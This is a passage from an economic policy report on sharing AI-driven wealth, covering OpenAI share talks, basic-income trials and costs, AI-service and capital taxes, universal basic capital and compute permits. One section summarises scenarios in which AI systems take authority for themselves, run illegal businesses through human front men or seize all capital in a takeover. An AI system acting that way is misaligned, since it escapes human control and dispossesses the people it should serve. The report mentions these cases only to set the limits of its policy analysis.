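Some investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. The Decoder similarly argues that close ties to the government could protect OpenAI from regulation just before it sells shares to the public. The timing gives the critics some support, because in July OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with the government while the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. No published evidence shows that either side offered to trade shares for lighter rules.

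The financial incentive would be fairly weak. If a new regulation cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $6 billion, or $18 per American, which is less than the federal government spends in a day. Congress would hardly reject a popular law to save that amount, though what officials might decide about the safety of a particular model is a separate question.

Politicians may still care about a stake for other reasons. Trump told TIME magazine that the government had made about $60 billion on its shares in Intel, and a president who boasts about the government's investments won't want them to fall. But he already opposes AI regulation, saying it could put companies out of business, so OpenAI has little need to give the government shares to win his protection. The stake would be more useful to OpenAI once a less friendly president inherited it.

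Government ownership could also work against the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned against government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. Even with a small stake, a government can put a great deal of pressure on a company because it also has the power to regulate it.

The Decoder also worries that a government with shares in OpenAI would be more likely to rescue it with public money. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government support but quickly withdrew the idea, and Altman said that the market should deal with the company if its bets failed. A 5 per cent stake would probably make little difference to whether the government stepped in. In 2008 the American government rescued banks in which it owned no shares, because it feared what their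 collapse would do to everyone else.

The best defence of voluntary promises is that they are achievable. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a tax might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs the agreement of individual companies rather than a parliamentary majority. The talks over OpenAI's shares weaken this defence, since more than a year of discussion has produced no announced deal. According to Axios, a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The administration has taken stakes in other companies without one, as DeHaven of the Cato Institute complained to CBS News, so it might try to accept OpenAI's shares on its own authority. But only Congress can authorise public spending, so a national fund that paid citizens would almost certainly need its approval.

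A small stake may still be worth accepting if it comes without conditions and Congress remains free to tax the companies later. It would be a bad deal if the companies could use it to argue that they had already paid their share. Sanders's opponents could present a 5 per cent gift as the reasonable alternative to taking half, although the gift would pay each person about 1 per cent as much.

### People outside the United States

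A national fund pays only the people of one country, while AI may replace workers everywhere. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of nearly 1.2 billion. Even if every American used it, about 70 per cent of users would live in other countries. The subscribers among them would help to increase the value of an American fund that paid them nothing.

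Other governments can tax AI services that companies sell to their citizens, but a poor country has less to tax and less bargaining power. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists narrowing the gap between countries that lead and lag in AI as one purpose of sharing profits. Anthropic says the principles behind its framework are meant to be global, but its detailed proposals are for the United States.

The windfall clause has an advantage here because a company can donate across borders. In the example from O'Keefe and colleagues, $49 would make little difference to most Americans, but it is more than two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

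The Windfall Trust has explored a permanent institution for this purpose. AI companies would put money or shares into an international trust, which would pay a dividend to people worldwide. The trust would need far larger contributions than anyone has offered. If it received 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic and paid out 5 per cent of the stake's value each year, each of the world's 8.3 billion people would get about 83 cents a year. Paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost $8.3 trillion, or about 7 per cent of present world output.

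A trust could start without a treaty, since charities already send cash directly to poor people in other countries. The companies' directors would have to agree to the gifts, and shareholders could challenge a very large one in court. The companies would also have to accept trustees they did not control. Otherwise, the trust could release them from their promises, as OpenAI's non-profit did. Governments in the receiving countries would need to let the payments through and help identify who was entitled to them. Some would refuse if the money might reach their opponents.

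The AI companies' home governments would have the most power to stop a global dividend. The United States could tax the profits before they reached the trust or restrict transfers to particular countries, and American voters who had lost their jobs might well demand that the money stay at home. The trust would miss Chinese companies' earnings unless China let them take part. A few American companies could set up a small global dividend on their own, but a large one would need the US government to let much of the money leave the country.

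## Universal basic income: what the cash trials found and what a national scheme would cost

A government that can win the vote can tax and pay its own citizens without relying on company gifts to fund a dividend. Universal basic income (UBI) is the simplest way to do so, and its supporters can point to many trials of cash payments. Most of these trials tested a guaranteed income, meaning unconditional cash for selected people, usually poor ones. Three of the best known took place in the United States, Kenya and Finland.

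| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Length | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois, from 2020 | 1,000 adults aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | 2,000 similar adults on $50 a month |
| GiveDirectly, rural Kenya, from 2018 | Adults in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month, or about $500 at once | 2 or 12 years for the monthly payments | 100 villages without payments |
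| Kela, Finland, from 2017 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2 years | About 173,000 other unemployed people |

### Texas and Illinois

Altman helped fund the OpenResearch trial because he thought a basic income might become necessary as AI replaced workers. Public research grants also supported the design and analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the payment raised it by 40 per cent. More than 95 per cent of participants answered the main surveys, and most let the researchers check their answers against state payroll records.

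Recipients worked somewhat less. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026) that recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market and worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its income from other sources fell by about 28 cents. Most of the extra time went on leisure.

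Recipients did not find better jobs, though some advocates expect cash to let people hold out for them. They stayed out of work longer, for an average of 8.6 months instead of 7.8, and the results rule out a wage gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but no more likely to start one, and the payments had no significant effect on how many earned a degree.

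OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a smaller effect on employment, with 72 per cent of recipients having a job at the end, against 74 per cent of the control group. The estimates differ mainly because they use different data. In their September 2025 version, Vivalt and colleagues reported a fall of 2.2 percentage points in the surveys, 6.6 points in payroll records and 3.9 points when they combined the two. Payroll records miss some casual work, so they would exaggerate the fall if recipients had moved into it. The surveys showed no sign of that, which makes the combined figure more believable than the survey figure alone.

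The health results were also modest. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large but short-lived improvements in stress and food security. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health or general wellbeing after the first year.

Recipients spent most of the money. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, measured at least $300 a month of extra spending, mainly on housing, food and cars. After allowing for purchases that people forgot to report, the economists estimate that recipients spent between 56 and 74 cents of each dollar on goods and services. Households also gave up 28 cents of other income for each dollar they received, which together with the spending accounts for nearly all the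 money. Savings rose a little, but so did debts, and recipients ended up no wealthier.

Recipients of payments this size bought more and worked a little less, but few made major changes to their lives. Vivalt and colleagues still estimate that each dollar of net public cost would give recipients close to a dollar's worth of benefit, because the fall in work would reduce tax revenue only modestly.

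### Kenya and Finland

The Kenyan trial comes closest to a universal payment because GiveDirectly, an American charity, paid every adult in the villages it chose. It promised 12 years of monthly payments to adults in 44 villages and two years to those in another 80, and gave adults in 71 more a lump sum equal to the two years of payments. In 2023, Abhijit Banerjee and four other economists published results covering roughly the first two years, by the end of which adults in all three groups had received about the same amount.

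The lump sum and the promise of 12 years of payments both led to many more small businesses and higher business income, while two years of monthly payments had noticeably smaller effects. A shop or a sewing machine costs far more than one $22.50 payment, so small monthly payments tend to be spent on food. People who could count on 12 years of payments raised larger sums by joining savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the whole pot. Recipients did not work fewer hours overall, but they moved from working for others to working for themselves.

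This is good evidence for giving poor people capital in places where capital is scarce, and GiveDirectly has since moved towards large one-time payments. The evidence is weaker for a country where advanced AI is widespread, because a person who bought a sewing machine there might have to compete with an automated factory.

Finland ran a narrower trial, in which Kela, the national benefits agency, paid recipients about as much as the basic unemployment benefit they already received but let them keep it if they found work. Most people gained little money unless they took a job, so the trial mainly shows whether people work more when they can keep the benefit. In the first year it made no measurable difference to employment. In the second, recipients worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group. But the government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit in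 January 2018, which affected the comparison group more, so the basic income may not have caused the difference.

Finnish recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, so the gap may partly reflect who chose to reply.

### A hundred more pilots

Many American cities have run their own trials, often with federal pandemic money. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count 122 trials that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 assigned people at random and reported effects on employment. In those 30, the share of recipients in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

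The results behind that average vary widely. Among the trials published in 2025, one in Rochester, New York, gave 351 people $6,000 each and found employment 11.8 percentage points higher than in the control group. Another in Montgomery County, Maryland, with 200 recipients, found it 18.9 points lower. Cash probably does not have opposite effects in the two places. Half of the 30 trials had no more than about 150 recipients, and in the trials where Corinth and Mayhew could measure this, an average of 37 per cent of participants had dropped out of the data. If people who found jobs were more or less likely than others to keep answering surveys, the results would be badly skewed.

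The results of the four largest trials, each with at least 500 recipients, agree more closely. Their effects on employment ranged from roughly zero to a fall of 5 percentage points, and the average was a fall of 3.2 points. The largest trial, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55 per cent of its sample, but the average is close to the OpenResearch result and to the findings of older research on how people respond to extra income. That average implies that raising a household's income by 10 per cent lowers employment by about 1.8 per cent.

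Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, but they list every trial's result and warn against relying on any of them to predict the effects of a national scheme. With so many results, people on both sides can find some that support their view. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, describes contradictory headlines about the same wave of trials, including one that said no-strings cash leaves the poor worse off.

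A German trial suggests that people with steady jobs may cut back on work even less. The German Institute for Economic Research reported in 2025 on 122 people, all living alone, who received €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. The sample is too small to rule out a fall like the American one.

### What no trial has tested

All these payments had an end date. Someone who knows the money will stop in three years has a reason to keep her job, but also to take time off while the money lasts. In the OpenResearch trial, the reduction in work grew over time, then seemed to shrink as the end approached and recipients looked harder for jobs. A permanent income might therefore reduce work by more, though nobody can say by how much. It might also change what people study, or how they regard neighbours who don't work.

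Few people received the money, and a thousand recipients scattered among millions cannot change rents or wages. But if every tenant in a city had another $1,000 a month, landlords might well charge more, and if many workers cut their hours, employers might have to pay more to keep them. The Kenyan trial captures some of these effects because whole villages received money, but those villages could buy goods from a much larger economy in which most people received nothing.

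Donors financed the Kenyan trial, and Finland's government did not raise taxes to finance its own. Neither trial therefore measured the effects of the new taxes that a national scheme would need. These taxes could discourage work or investment more than the payments did.

The trials' biggest limitation is that participants could still find work. The cash supplemented wages, or benefits that people could leave by taking a job. If transformative AI had replaced most workers, the effect on working hours, which researchers have measured most carefully, would hardly matter, because machines would do the work. Whether people could live on the payment would matter much more. A full-time worker on the average private-sector wage earns about $79,000 a year. A UBI of $12,000 would replace 15 per cent of that, and is below the federal poverty line for someone living alone, which was $15,650 in 2025.

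### The bill for $1,000 a month

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or about 10.5 per cent of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the scheme would take 62 per cent of its revenue. The government already spent about $1.8 trillion more than it collected that year.

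Supporters reply that this figure exaggerates the burden, because many people would pay for their own UBI through higher taxes. Suppose a flat tax of 10.5 per cent applied to all income. Someone earning $40,000 would pay $4,200 and receive $12,000, a gain of $7,800. Someone earning $200,000 would pay $21,000 and receive the same $12,000, a loss of $9,000. The net amount moving from richer to poorer people would be much smaller than $3.24 trillion. This is a fair point about who bears the cost, but the government would still have to collect the full sum, and no real tax reaches all income.

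Scrapping other benefits would save less than it seems. The average retired worker receives about $2,000 a month from Social Security, the public pension scheme, and replacing it with UBI would halve that payment. If Social Security were kept, the government would have to fund the full cost of UBI on top of it.

AI companies could not pay for UBI today even if the government took all their revenue. At their third-quarter rate, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year. That would pay for 12 days of UBI, or $33 a month for each adult.

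### How much AI would have to earn

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become before the public's share of its income could pay for a transfer of this size. He divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that only people can do, and finds that AI can fund the transfer if

γ ≥ [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × m)]^σ, where m = α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ and ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

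The symbols stand for the following:

- γ (gamma) is AI's productivity on the tasks that machines can do, where 1 is the level of automation before AI.
- b is the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP.
- Θ (capital theta) is the share of AI income, after running costs, that the public captures through taxes or ownership.
- c is the share of AI income that goes on running costs and compliance.
- α (alpha) is the share of tasks that machines can do.
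- κ (kappa) is the value of capital divided by a year's output.
- σ (sigma) measures how easily one task can substitute for another.
- A is general productivity.

For the United States, Nayebi sets b at 0.11, which is $12,000 for each adult as a share of GDP in 2024. He sets Θ at 0.145, about the effective rate of federal corporate tax, c at 0.6, α at 0.42 and σ at 0.66. His figures for saving and depreciation make κ about 3.3. If A is 1, m comes to about 0.146, and the formula gives

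[0.11 ÷ (0.145 × 0.4 × 0.146)]^0.66 ≈ 5.4

Nayebi reports a threshold of 5.6, meaning AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the public captured a third of AI income instead of 14.5 per cent, the threshold would fall to 3.2. He concludes that governments can do as much by improving how they tax or own AI as by waiting for better AI, and that the first increases in the public share help most. A market with only a few AI firms also lowers the threshold because their profits are larger, though he does not recommend monopoly for that reason.

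The model assumes that machines can never do more than 42 per cent of tasks and that no new kinds of work appear. It also assumes that capital stays in a fixed proportion to output, and it leaves out any effect of the tax on investment. Its figure for running costs is a guess based on outside estimates of OpenAI's finances, and other plausible values put the American threshold anywhere from 4.8 to 7.6. Nayebi presents the result as a stress test, not a forecast.

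A more serious problem in the American case is that the AI income required could exceed GDP. If running costs take 60 cents of each dollar of AI income and the public captures 14.5 per cent of the rest, it receives 5.8 cents. To raise 11 per cent of GDP at that rate, AI income would have to equal 190 per cent of GDP, which is impossible however capable AI becomes. At a capture rate of one third, AI income would have to be 83 per cent of GDP, which is possible but would leave very little for wages. With Nayebi's running costs, the public would have to capture at least 27.5 per cent before AI of any capability could pay for this UBI. His argument for raising public capture is therefore stronger than his threshold of 5.6 suggests.

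In Nayebi's equation for output, ρ is negative, so raising γ while capital and labour stay the same increases the machines' share of income but reduces total output. The threshold therefore cannot show how much the economy would have to grow.

The table shows how large the American economy would have to be, compared with its present size, to fund UBI from AI profits, meaning what is left after running costs. This assumes that UBI stays at $12,000 in today's money and that the government can spend whatever it captures from those profits.

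| AI profits as a share of GDP | Government captures 14.5% | Government captures one third |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 40% | 1.8 times | No growth needed |

All capital income together has mostly been 20 to 40 per cent of national income in developed countries, so even in the first row AI is already an enormous source of profit. The economy would take about 58 years to grow to 3.1 times its present size at 2 per cent a year, but a little over four years at 30 per cent.

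Growth helps only because the payment in this example stays fixed, and Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed UBI matters less as the economy grows. If the payment rose in line with GDP, AI profits would have to reach almost a third of GDP at the higher capture rate, however large the economy became. A government could also tax land, consumption or other profits, so it would not have to wait until AI profits could fund the whole scheme. But a large UBI within the next few years would be mostly a transfer between today's taxpayers.

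### Depending on the budget

UBI leaves people dependent on a government that may change its mind. Alaska's legislators cut their state's much smaller dividend when money was short, and a national scheme costing $3.24 trillion would be the first target for cuts in any budget crisis.

Law can reduce this risk. Social Security payments continue without an annual vote unless Congress changes the law, which politicians are reluctant to do because pensioners vote. A payment to every adult would have even more defenders. It would also give officials less power over individuals than benefits that require proof of need or good behaviour. But people who had never had jobs would find it harder than pensioners to claim that they had earned the money.

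Noreena Hertz, who leads research on AI at University College London's Policy Lab, objects that such an income would be enough to live on but not enough to challenge those in power. She would therefore combine payments with democratic control over how AI develops. Like Huang and Manning, she fears that owners will refuse to share once their wealth is secure. The same risk applies equally to public shareholdings, since owners who could block a tax could block those too.

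### Living without a job

Hertz also argues that no payment can replace the structure and sense of being needed that work gives people, and that without work they might become well-fed spectators. Research on unemployment supports part of this, as people who lose their jobs tend to be less happy than their loss of income alone would explain.

However, workers replaced by machines lose their jobs with or without UBI, and the payment at least keeps them out of poverty. Most trial participants who had jobs kept them, so cash does not destroy the wish to work. Many retired people also live contentedly without jobs, though they have usually had a career and most people their age are retired too. Unemployment may hurt less when it is normal and carries no shame.

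The trials are otherwise not very reassuring. In the OpenResearch trial, people who worked less mainly gained leisure and did not spend more time on childcare or self-improvement, and the early rise in wellbeing disappeared within about a year. The loss of meaning is a good argument for adding to cash payments rather than reducing them. Hertz would spend part of the gains on care, education, the arts and local democracy.

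### Who still wants it

Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, arguing that automation would destroy jobs. Elon Musk now predicts a "universal high income" from the state in a world where work is optional. Hertz reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI instead prefers a "universal basic provision", which would treat access to powerful AI almost as an entitlement. Altman has moved from cash towards shares and computing capacity, and Huang and Manning would rather spread assets and skills before people need help.

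Some advocates of cash now make a narrower case than UBI. *Right on Time*, a paper from the Economic Security Project, an American group that funded some of the earliest pilots, argues that money has its largest and most consistent effects during transitions, and cites job losses from AI as a growing reason to provide it then. Employers lay off or dismiss 21 million American workers a year. Paying $1,000 a month for six months after each job loss would cost $126 billion, about 4 per cent of the cost of UBI. A government could afford this now, and it would suit the early years of automation, when most people who lose a job can still find another. If they could not, six months of payments would only delay their poverty, and they would need an income that did not depend on finding work.

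## Income or capital: what each kind of transfer does as automation advances

Once wages shrink, people need an income from whatever still earns money. A government could tax AI services, tax the owners of hardware, or give everyone a share of the hardware. Today all three would reach many of the same companies, but automation changes which owners receive the income, so a tax that works now may raise little later. Growiec and colleagues use a simple model to identify which policies would remain effective.

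### Who earns what when cognitive work is cheap

In the model, all production needs physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital covers every machine that acts on the world, including robots and computing hardware. Cognitive work directs those machines, and people or AI can supply it. Growiec and colleagues write this as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where Y is output, K is physical capital, and G combines human cognitive work (H) with that of AI into a total, S. Capital and cognitive work need each other. A lorry delivers nothing without a driver, whether the driver is a person or a program, and a driver delivers nothing without a lorry.

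One of the simplest functions that fits this description is

Y = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/S)

If everyone earns roughly what their contribution adds to output, the owners of capital receive S ÷ (K + S) of all income, so their share grows as cognitive work (S) becomes more abundant compared with hardware (K). The table uses invented quantities and assumes that one unit of AI work can exactly replace one unit of human work.

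| Case | Hardware | Human work | AI work | Output | Hardware owners' income | Workers' income | AI owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Some AI, same hardware | 100 | 100 | 800 | 180 | 162 | 2 | 16 |
| Much more AI, same hardware | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 198 | 196 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Some AI, more hardware | 900 | 100 | 800 | 900 | 450 | 50 | 400 |

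If AI arrives and the supply of hardware does not grow, workers' income falls from 50 to 2 because their work is no longer scarce. The owners of AI software gain at first, but their income drops from 16 to 2 when AI becomes twelve times more abundant. The price of software collapses because software, unlike a data centre, can be copied at almost no cost.

Workers do much better if hardware grows as fast as total cognitive work. Output is then nine times higher and workers still earn 50, although their share of income has dropped from a half to about 6 per cent. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues from similar arithmetic that workers may need less help than people think. If AI raised growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year, output after ten years would be 34 per cent higher than without AI. Workers' share of income could then fall from 60 to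 about 45 per cent without reducing their total income. At 10 per cent growth, it could fall to about 28 per cent.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points to nearly the same balance in an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, where the labour share falls to 45.2 per cent by 2030 but output is 32.4 per cent higher than without AI. Workers' total income would be unchanged, while income from capital would be about 81 per cent higher. Even with that total unchanged, many workers could have lost their jobs while others' pay soared.

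### From useful tool to takeover

While AI remains a tool that needs a person to use it, more AI makes human labour scarcer relative to AI. AI's share of total income rises at first and then shrinks, until nearly all income goes to workers and owners of capital. Inequality also rises at first, then falls back towards its earlier level.

Partial automation follows a similar course but takes longer. AI does some essential tasks alone, and people move into the others. Production still needs those remaining tasks, so their cost rises relative to automated ones, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. A hospital with free diagnoses would still need nurses and would spend a growing share of its budget on them. This keeps up labour's share of income but does not protect every worker. Growiec and colleagues expect higher wages for people whose work is essential and hard to automate, while anyone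 whose whole job AI can do would earn no more than the AI costs.

Under full automation, AI can do every essential task, and hardware replaces human work as the bottleneck. In the limit, all income goes to owners of physical capital rather than to workers or AI software, so income inequality depends only on who owns the hardware.

This result requires AI's cognitive work to keep growing faster than hardware, which it may well do, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. But the paper also assumes that capital and total cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, this assumption would lead to the case in the table with more hardware, in which the owners of AI keep a large share. Market power could have the same effect, because a company with the only good model could charge far more than its software costs to copy. More than half of Anthropic's revenue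 goes on compute and infrastructure, which fits the prediction about hardware so far, but a company growing that fast would spend heavily on compute in any case.

Growiec and colleagues also consider what would happen if AI systems kept the income themselves. In a dual economy, autonomous systems run their own businesses alongside people's, either because companies gave them that authority or because the systems took it. They might gain legal personhood, work through human front men or operate illegally. As long as they respected property rights, people would keep their own capital, but the AI economy would grow so much faster that people's share of world output would shrink towards zero. Inequality among people might fall, because the fastest-growing fortunes would no longer belong to people.

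In a takeover, AI systems seize all the capital, and people receive whatever income the systems allow, possibly none. Growiec and colleagues state that all their policy analysis assumes people avoid a takeover. Their ranking of policies can therefore help a government choose how to share the gains from AI, but not how to divide its effort between sharing those gains and keeping AI under human control.

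### Taxes on AI services and taxes on capital

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a surcharge on each use of a model, collected at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce it through existing systems for overseeing compute, and that the money would go to the country where people use the AI, wherever the model runs. *The AI Dividend* (2023) describes an earlier American version, in which AI companies would pay a monthly fee on what their systems produce and the Department of Commerce would divide the money equally among all adults every quarter. The first payment would be a paper cheque, to make sure the public noticed.

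In the model, a tax on AI services can at first reduce inequality by more than a capital tax, because ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. This effect fades as AI owners' income shrinks. In the table's case with much more AI and the same hardware, taxing all of AI owners' income would raise 2 out of an output of 198, while a 20 per cent tax on hardware owners' income would raise 39.

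Real token taxes might last longer than this suggests. The model separates income from software and income from hardware, but a customer who buys an AI service pays for both, so a percentage surcharge on the price would also tax hardware income. It would miss companies that run AI on their own machines and sell no AI services, such as automated factories. A surcharge may still be the best tax available to a country that imports its AI, since the hardware and its owners are abroad.

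Under full automation, if all income comes from capital, a 40 per cent tax on that income cuts the Gini coefficient by 40 per cent, provided the government divides the revenue equally. Trammell and Patel calculated that the American coefficient would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 if nearly all income came from capital. Returning it to 0.42 would take a 44 per cent tax on all capital income, with no loopholes and no fall in investment. That is about three times the effective federal corporate tax rate that Nayebi used.

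Such a rate would be hard to enforce because capital moves abroad much more easily than people do. Growiec and colleagues expect that, without international cooperation, companies would use tax havens and shift profits between countries.

The general idea has some support in the industry it would tax. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to shift taxation from wages towards corporate income and capital gains, and has suggested a tax on automated work. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla would tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. The exemption would help only people who still had wages.

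Other taxes are harder to avoid. Land cannot be moved, and electricity meters already measure energy use, but natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of all income. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues summarise, favour consumption taxes during the transition because a constant rate does not discourage investment. They warn that these taxes may fail under full automation if AI uses a large part of output for something other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

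### Equal payments in a growing economy

Growiec and colleagues claim that UBI on its own is neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to every income does not change the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). If one person has an income of 20 and another has 180, the variance is 6,400 both before and after each receives 50. But the richer person's income falls from nine times the poorer person's to just over three times. In a footnote, Growiec and colleagues concede that the Gini coefficient would change "slightly", but in this example it falls by a third, from 0.40 to 0.27.

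The claim also fails by the paper's own measure of inequality. Growiec and colleagues divide each income by the average before calculating the variance, so that proportional growth does not affect the result. By that measure, inequality in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.28. They are right, however, that the effect depends heavily on who pays.

| Source of the two payments of 50 | Poorer person's income | Richer person's income | Gini coefficient |
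|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 20 | 180 | 0.40 |
| Money from outside, such as a foreign gift | 70 | 230 | 0.27 |
| A 50% tax on both incomes | 60 | 140 | 0.20 |
| A tax on the richer person only | 70 | 130 | 0.15 |

A fixed payment also reduces inequality less as the economy grows. If both original incomes rise tenfold and the outside payment stays at 50, the Gini coefficient goes back up to 0.38. If the payment rises tenfold as well, the coefficient stays at 0.27.

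A government can prevent this by indexing the payment to something that grows. The choice of index matters when capital's share is rising. Suppose output is 100, capital earns 40, and the payment is a quarter of that, or 10. If output grows to 1,000 and capital earns 900, a fixed payment would still be 10, one linked to output would be 100, and one linked to capital income would be 225. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a formula that makes the payment grow more slowly than their profits.

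If a fixed payment kept up with prices, its recipients could buy the same goods as before. But they would fall behind in the competition for things that machines cannot produce more of, such as land in a popular city.

### Shares that people cannot sell

Universal basic capital (UBC) needs no formula, because dividends can rise with profits. If everyone had equal personal shares in 44 per cent of all capital, incomes under full automation would be the same as under the 44 per cent tax. Growiec and colleagues speculate that UBC would be more durable, because a tax gives owners more reason to hide income or move their capital abroad.

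But the government first has to get the shares. If it demands them from companies more than once, investors will treat the demands as a tax, as they would the matching shares in Sanders's bill. A plan by Garman, cited by Growiec and colleagues, would have large companies contribute part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to citizens. The contribution could depend on a company's sales within the country, so a company could not reduce its contribution by moving its headquarters abroad.

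Personal shares reduce inequality only while people keep them. Someone who is behind on the rent may need to sell, and most buyers would be people who already own capital. After some years, ownership could be about as concentrated as it was before. Growiec and colleagues would therefore stop people from selling their shares or accumulating other people's.

The ban would also have to cover borrowing against the shares, since a person who gives up thirty years of dividends for cash today has effectively sold them. Trammell and Ho (2026) raise the same concern about UBI in *Controlling the capital after AGI* and note that American law already forbids people to borrow against their Social Security.

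These restrictions make the shares less useful. Lump sums helped people in the Kenyan cash trial start businesses, but people who cannot sell their shares cannot use them to open a shop or put down a deposit on a house. If the shares also carry no vote, they differ from a UBI linked to profits mainly in their legal form.

Korinek and Lockwood favour UBC partly as insurance, according to Growiec and colleagues. Like Sanders's fund, personal AI shares would be worth most if AI took over people's work. A fixed UBI does not adjust, so it could be unaffordable if AI fell short of expectations and needlessly small if AI succeeded. Korinek and Lockwood add that spreading ownership early could avoid high capital taxes later.

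The insurance works only if people own shares in the companies that receive the income. In the full-automation scenario, income flows to the owners of hardware, and the share going to AI software shrinks. A worker with shares only in AI developers could lose her job to AI and then see competition wipe out the developers' profits. She would also need shares in the owners of chips, data centres and robots.

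A milder approach is to help workers buy assets themselves. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites the 401(k), an employer-sponsored retirement account, as a policy that gave many people access to financial assets. But 42 per cent of Americans still held no stock in 2022, decades after these accounts began. Workers would also have to buy most of their assets before automation goes far, while they still have wages to save.

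### How much control comes with the money

Trammell and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, rank proposals by how much control citizens would have over the capital itself. Charity from robot owners ranks lowest. UBI gives citizens slightly more control, because they elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. UBC gives the votes and dividends directly to citizens.

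At the top of the ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment with a kill switch. People could then withdraw machines from production as workers now withdraw their labour. They accept that this may sound cartoonish and that ways of destroying critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They include it to show how far control over capital could go.

Control matters because governments may neglect people whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho note that industrialisation brought workers together in cities and made it worthwhile to teach them to read, which helped them organise strikes and demand the vote. If machines replace workers, the conditions that supported democracy may disappear.

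However, Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support pensioners and others who do not work, and they use taxation to explain how this support can last. A rich person who cheats on her taxes faces courts and inspectors funded by other taxpayers, who pay partly because they would face the same treatment if they cheated. A similar arrangement could continue after full automation. In theory, it could even sustain private charity, if robot owners refused to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on that, since a shock or a new deal among the owners could end it. UBI is at least required by law, but the owners could try to change that law.

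Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking does not hold in every respect. A public fund with half the votes could stop a company's plans, whereas 340 million people with a few shares each would struggle to coordinate. Personal shares give better protection against a government that wants to punish its opponents, because the government would have to take property from particular people, who could go to court. That protection depends on the strength of the courts, however, and a government that kept the register of shares could freeze someone's account as easily as it could stop her UBI.

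People could also buy capital with their UBI, so a government needs a reason to choose capital for them. Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widespread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few owners, including people who would not have bought shares. And the state can do some things more cheaply on a large scale, such as investing in private companies that small savers cannot buy into.

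The OpenResearch trial somewhat supports the worry about saving, since its recipients spent most of the money and ended up no wealthier. But they had low incomes and knew the payments would stop, so people with a permanent income might save more. The argument about scale favours a public fund over millions of separate portfolios. The argument about domination is stronger for voting shares than for non-voting ones.

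### Permits that pay a dividend

A government can also charge for hardware before anyone builds it. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, models his proposal on the European Union's carbon market. In 2005 the EU capped total emissions and let companies trade permits, so those that could cut emissions cheaply sold their spare permits. Christoph would do the same for compute, weighting permits by risk to reward safer development. He suggests spending the proceeds on AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies.

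The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the Plan A scenario in *AI 2040* in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, delay it until 2040 and make AI research public. Governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of compute and robots. Companies bid for permits to build them, and most of the proceeds go to citizens. Companies can then trade the permits freely.

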